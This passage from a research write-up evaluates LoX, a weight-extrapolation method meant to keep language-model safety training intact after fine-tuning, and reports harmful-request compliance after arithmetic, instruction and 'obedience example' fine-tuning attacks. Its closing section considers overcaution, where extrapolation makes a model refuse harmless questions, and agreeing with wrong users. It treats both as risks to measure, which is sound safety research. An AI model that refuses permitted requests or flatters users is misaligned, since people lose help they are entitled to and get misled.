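The two findings may differ because Ji and colleagues used SFT and then trained directly against the safe behaviour, while fine-tuning on arithmetic weakens safety only as a side effect. Perin and colleagues' Llama results fit this explanation. Training on more pairs protected the model against ordinary fine-tuning but not against fine-tuning on a few examples designed to make it obey every request. Their Mistral results do not fit, because training on more pairs helped against the obedience examples but made the model less safe after arithmetic fine-tuning. Longer safety training therefore does not reliably make safety last.

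### Extending the main directions of safety training

LoX, a method from Perin and colleagues, extrapolates only the largest components of the change DPO makes to the weights. It used six components per matrix in the Llama model trained on 65,600 pairs and three in the other models.

The idea came from measuring how much of the total weight change lies along the largest components of the DPO change. The share along the ten largest fell from 43% to 17% during arithmetic training in the 22,500-pair model, and from 39% to 22% in the 65,600-pair model. Perin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning wears away the directions that matter for safety. But the share would also fall if fine-tuning only added large changes in other directions, so the measurement doesn't show that the change along the safety directions shrank.

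The table gives the share of harmful requests answered after three kinds of fine-tuning, without LoX and with it.

| Model | Pairs | After arithmetic | After general instructions | After obedience examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22,500 | 47% → 13% | 69% → 56% | 69% → 81% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65,600 | 11% → 0% | 32% → 9% | 84% → 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 22,500 | 12% → 10% | 80% → 77% | 48% → 16% |
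| Mistral 7B | 65,600 | 22% → 10% | 69% → 66% | 37% → 3% |

LoX lowered the rate in eleven of the twelve cases, though four of the reductions are too small to distinguish from chance. For Llama, LoX made up for the smaller dataset in one case. After training on arithmetic, the 22,500-pair model with LoX did about as well as the 65,600-pair model without it (13% against 11%). After training on general instructions, the 22,500-pair model with LoX still did much worse (56% against 32%). Perin and colleagues conclude that LoX works better on models trained with more data. On this evidence, LoX can supplement longer safety training but not replace it.

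The results for obedience examples are especially uncertain. The 42% for the larger Llama model is an average of three runs that gave 12%, 38% and 77%. The size of the extrapolation also mattered. With six components, an alpha of 0.5 raised that model's average rate from 84% to 98%, while an alpha of 1 lowered it to 47%. Choosing a small alpha out of caution would therefore have made the model less safe.

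For comparison, the team mixed a few safety examples into the fine-tuning data. This protected the larger Llama model better than LoX did when the rest of the data was general instructions (4% versus 9% with LoX) or obedience examples (14% versus 42%), but much worse when it was openly harmful examples (57% versus 9%). It also works only if whoever fine-tunes the model agrees to include the safety examples, while a developer can apply LoX before releasing the weights.

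LoX made the models' answers worse before any fine-tuning. On a scale from 1 to 5, it lowered the larger Llama model's helpfulness from 2.08 to 1.79 and its factual accuracy from 2.50 to 2.33. Extending the whole weight change, as ExPO does, lowered them further at the same alpha, to 1.53 and 1.93. The extrapolated models often shortened their refusals to a bare "No", and at higher alphas they wrote nonsense. For the Mistral model with 65,600 pairs, the team had to reduce alpha from 1.25 to 0.5 to avoid this. After fine-tuning, the difference was small. The larger Llama model solved 36.5% of arithmetic problems with LoX and 37.1% without it.

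### Could extrapolation strengthen unwanted behaviour?

ExPO could in principle amplify the side effects of safety training, as it already has with answer length and the alignment tax. One obvious risk is that a model trained on safety pairs will refuse harmless questions. Suppose that training raised the chance of refusing a certain harmless question from 1% to 3%. Under the logit approximation used earlier for ExPO, an alpha of 1.25 would raise that chance to about 11%, and an alpha of 2.5, which suited the 20% Zephyr run, would raise it to about 34%.

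Perin and colleagues tested safety only with harmful requests, on which a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The fall in helpfulness could be partly due to needless refusals, but it could equally come from the general damage a large alpha does. They did not measure whether LoX also amplifies other habits that preference labels can teach, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

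Extrapolation could also weaken refusals if preference training had already begun to weaken them. In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, DPO on pairs meant to encourage refusals made refusals rarer. They did not extrapolate that model, but moving its weights further in the same direction would probably have made refusals even rarer. A developer can check for both problems while searching for alpha by scoring each candidate on harmful requests and on harmless ones that resemble them.
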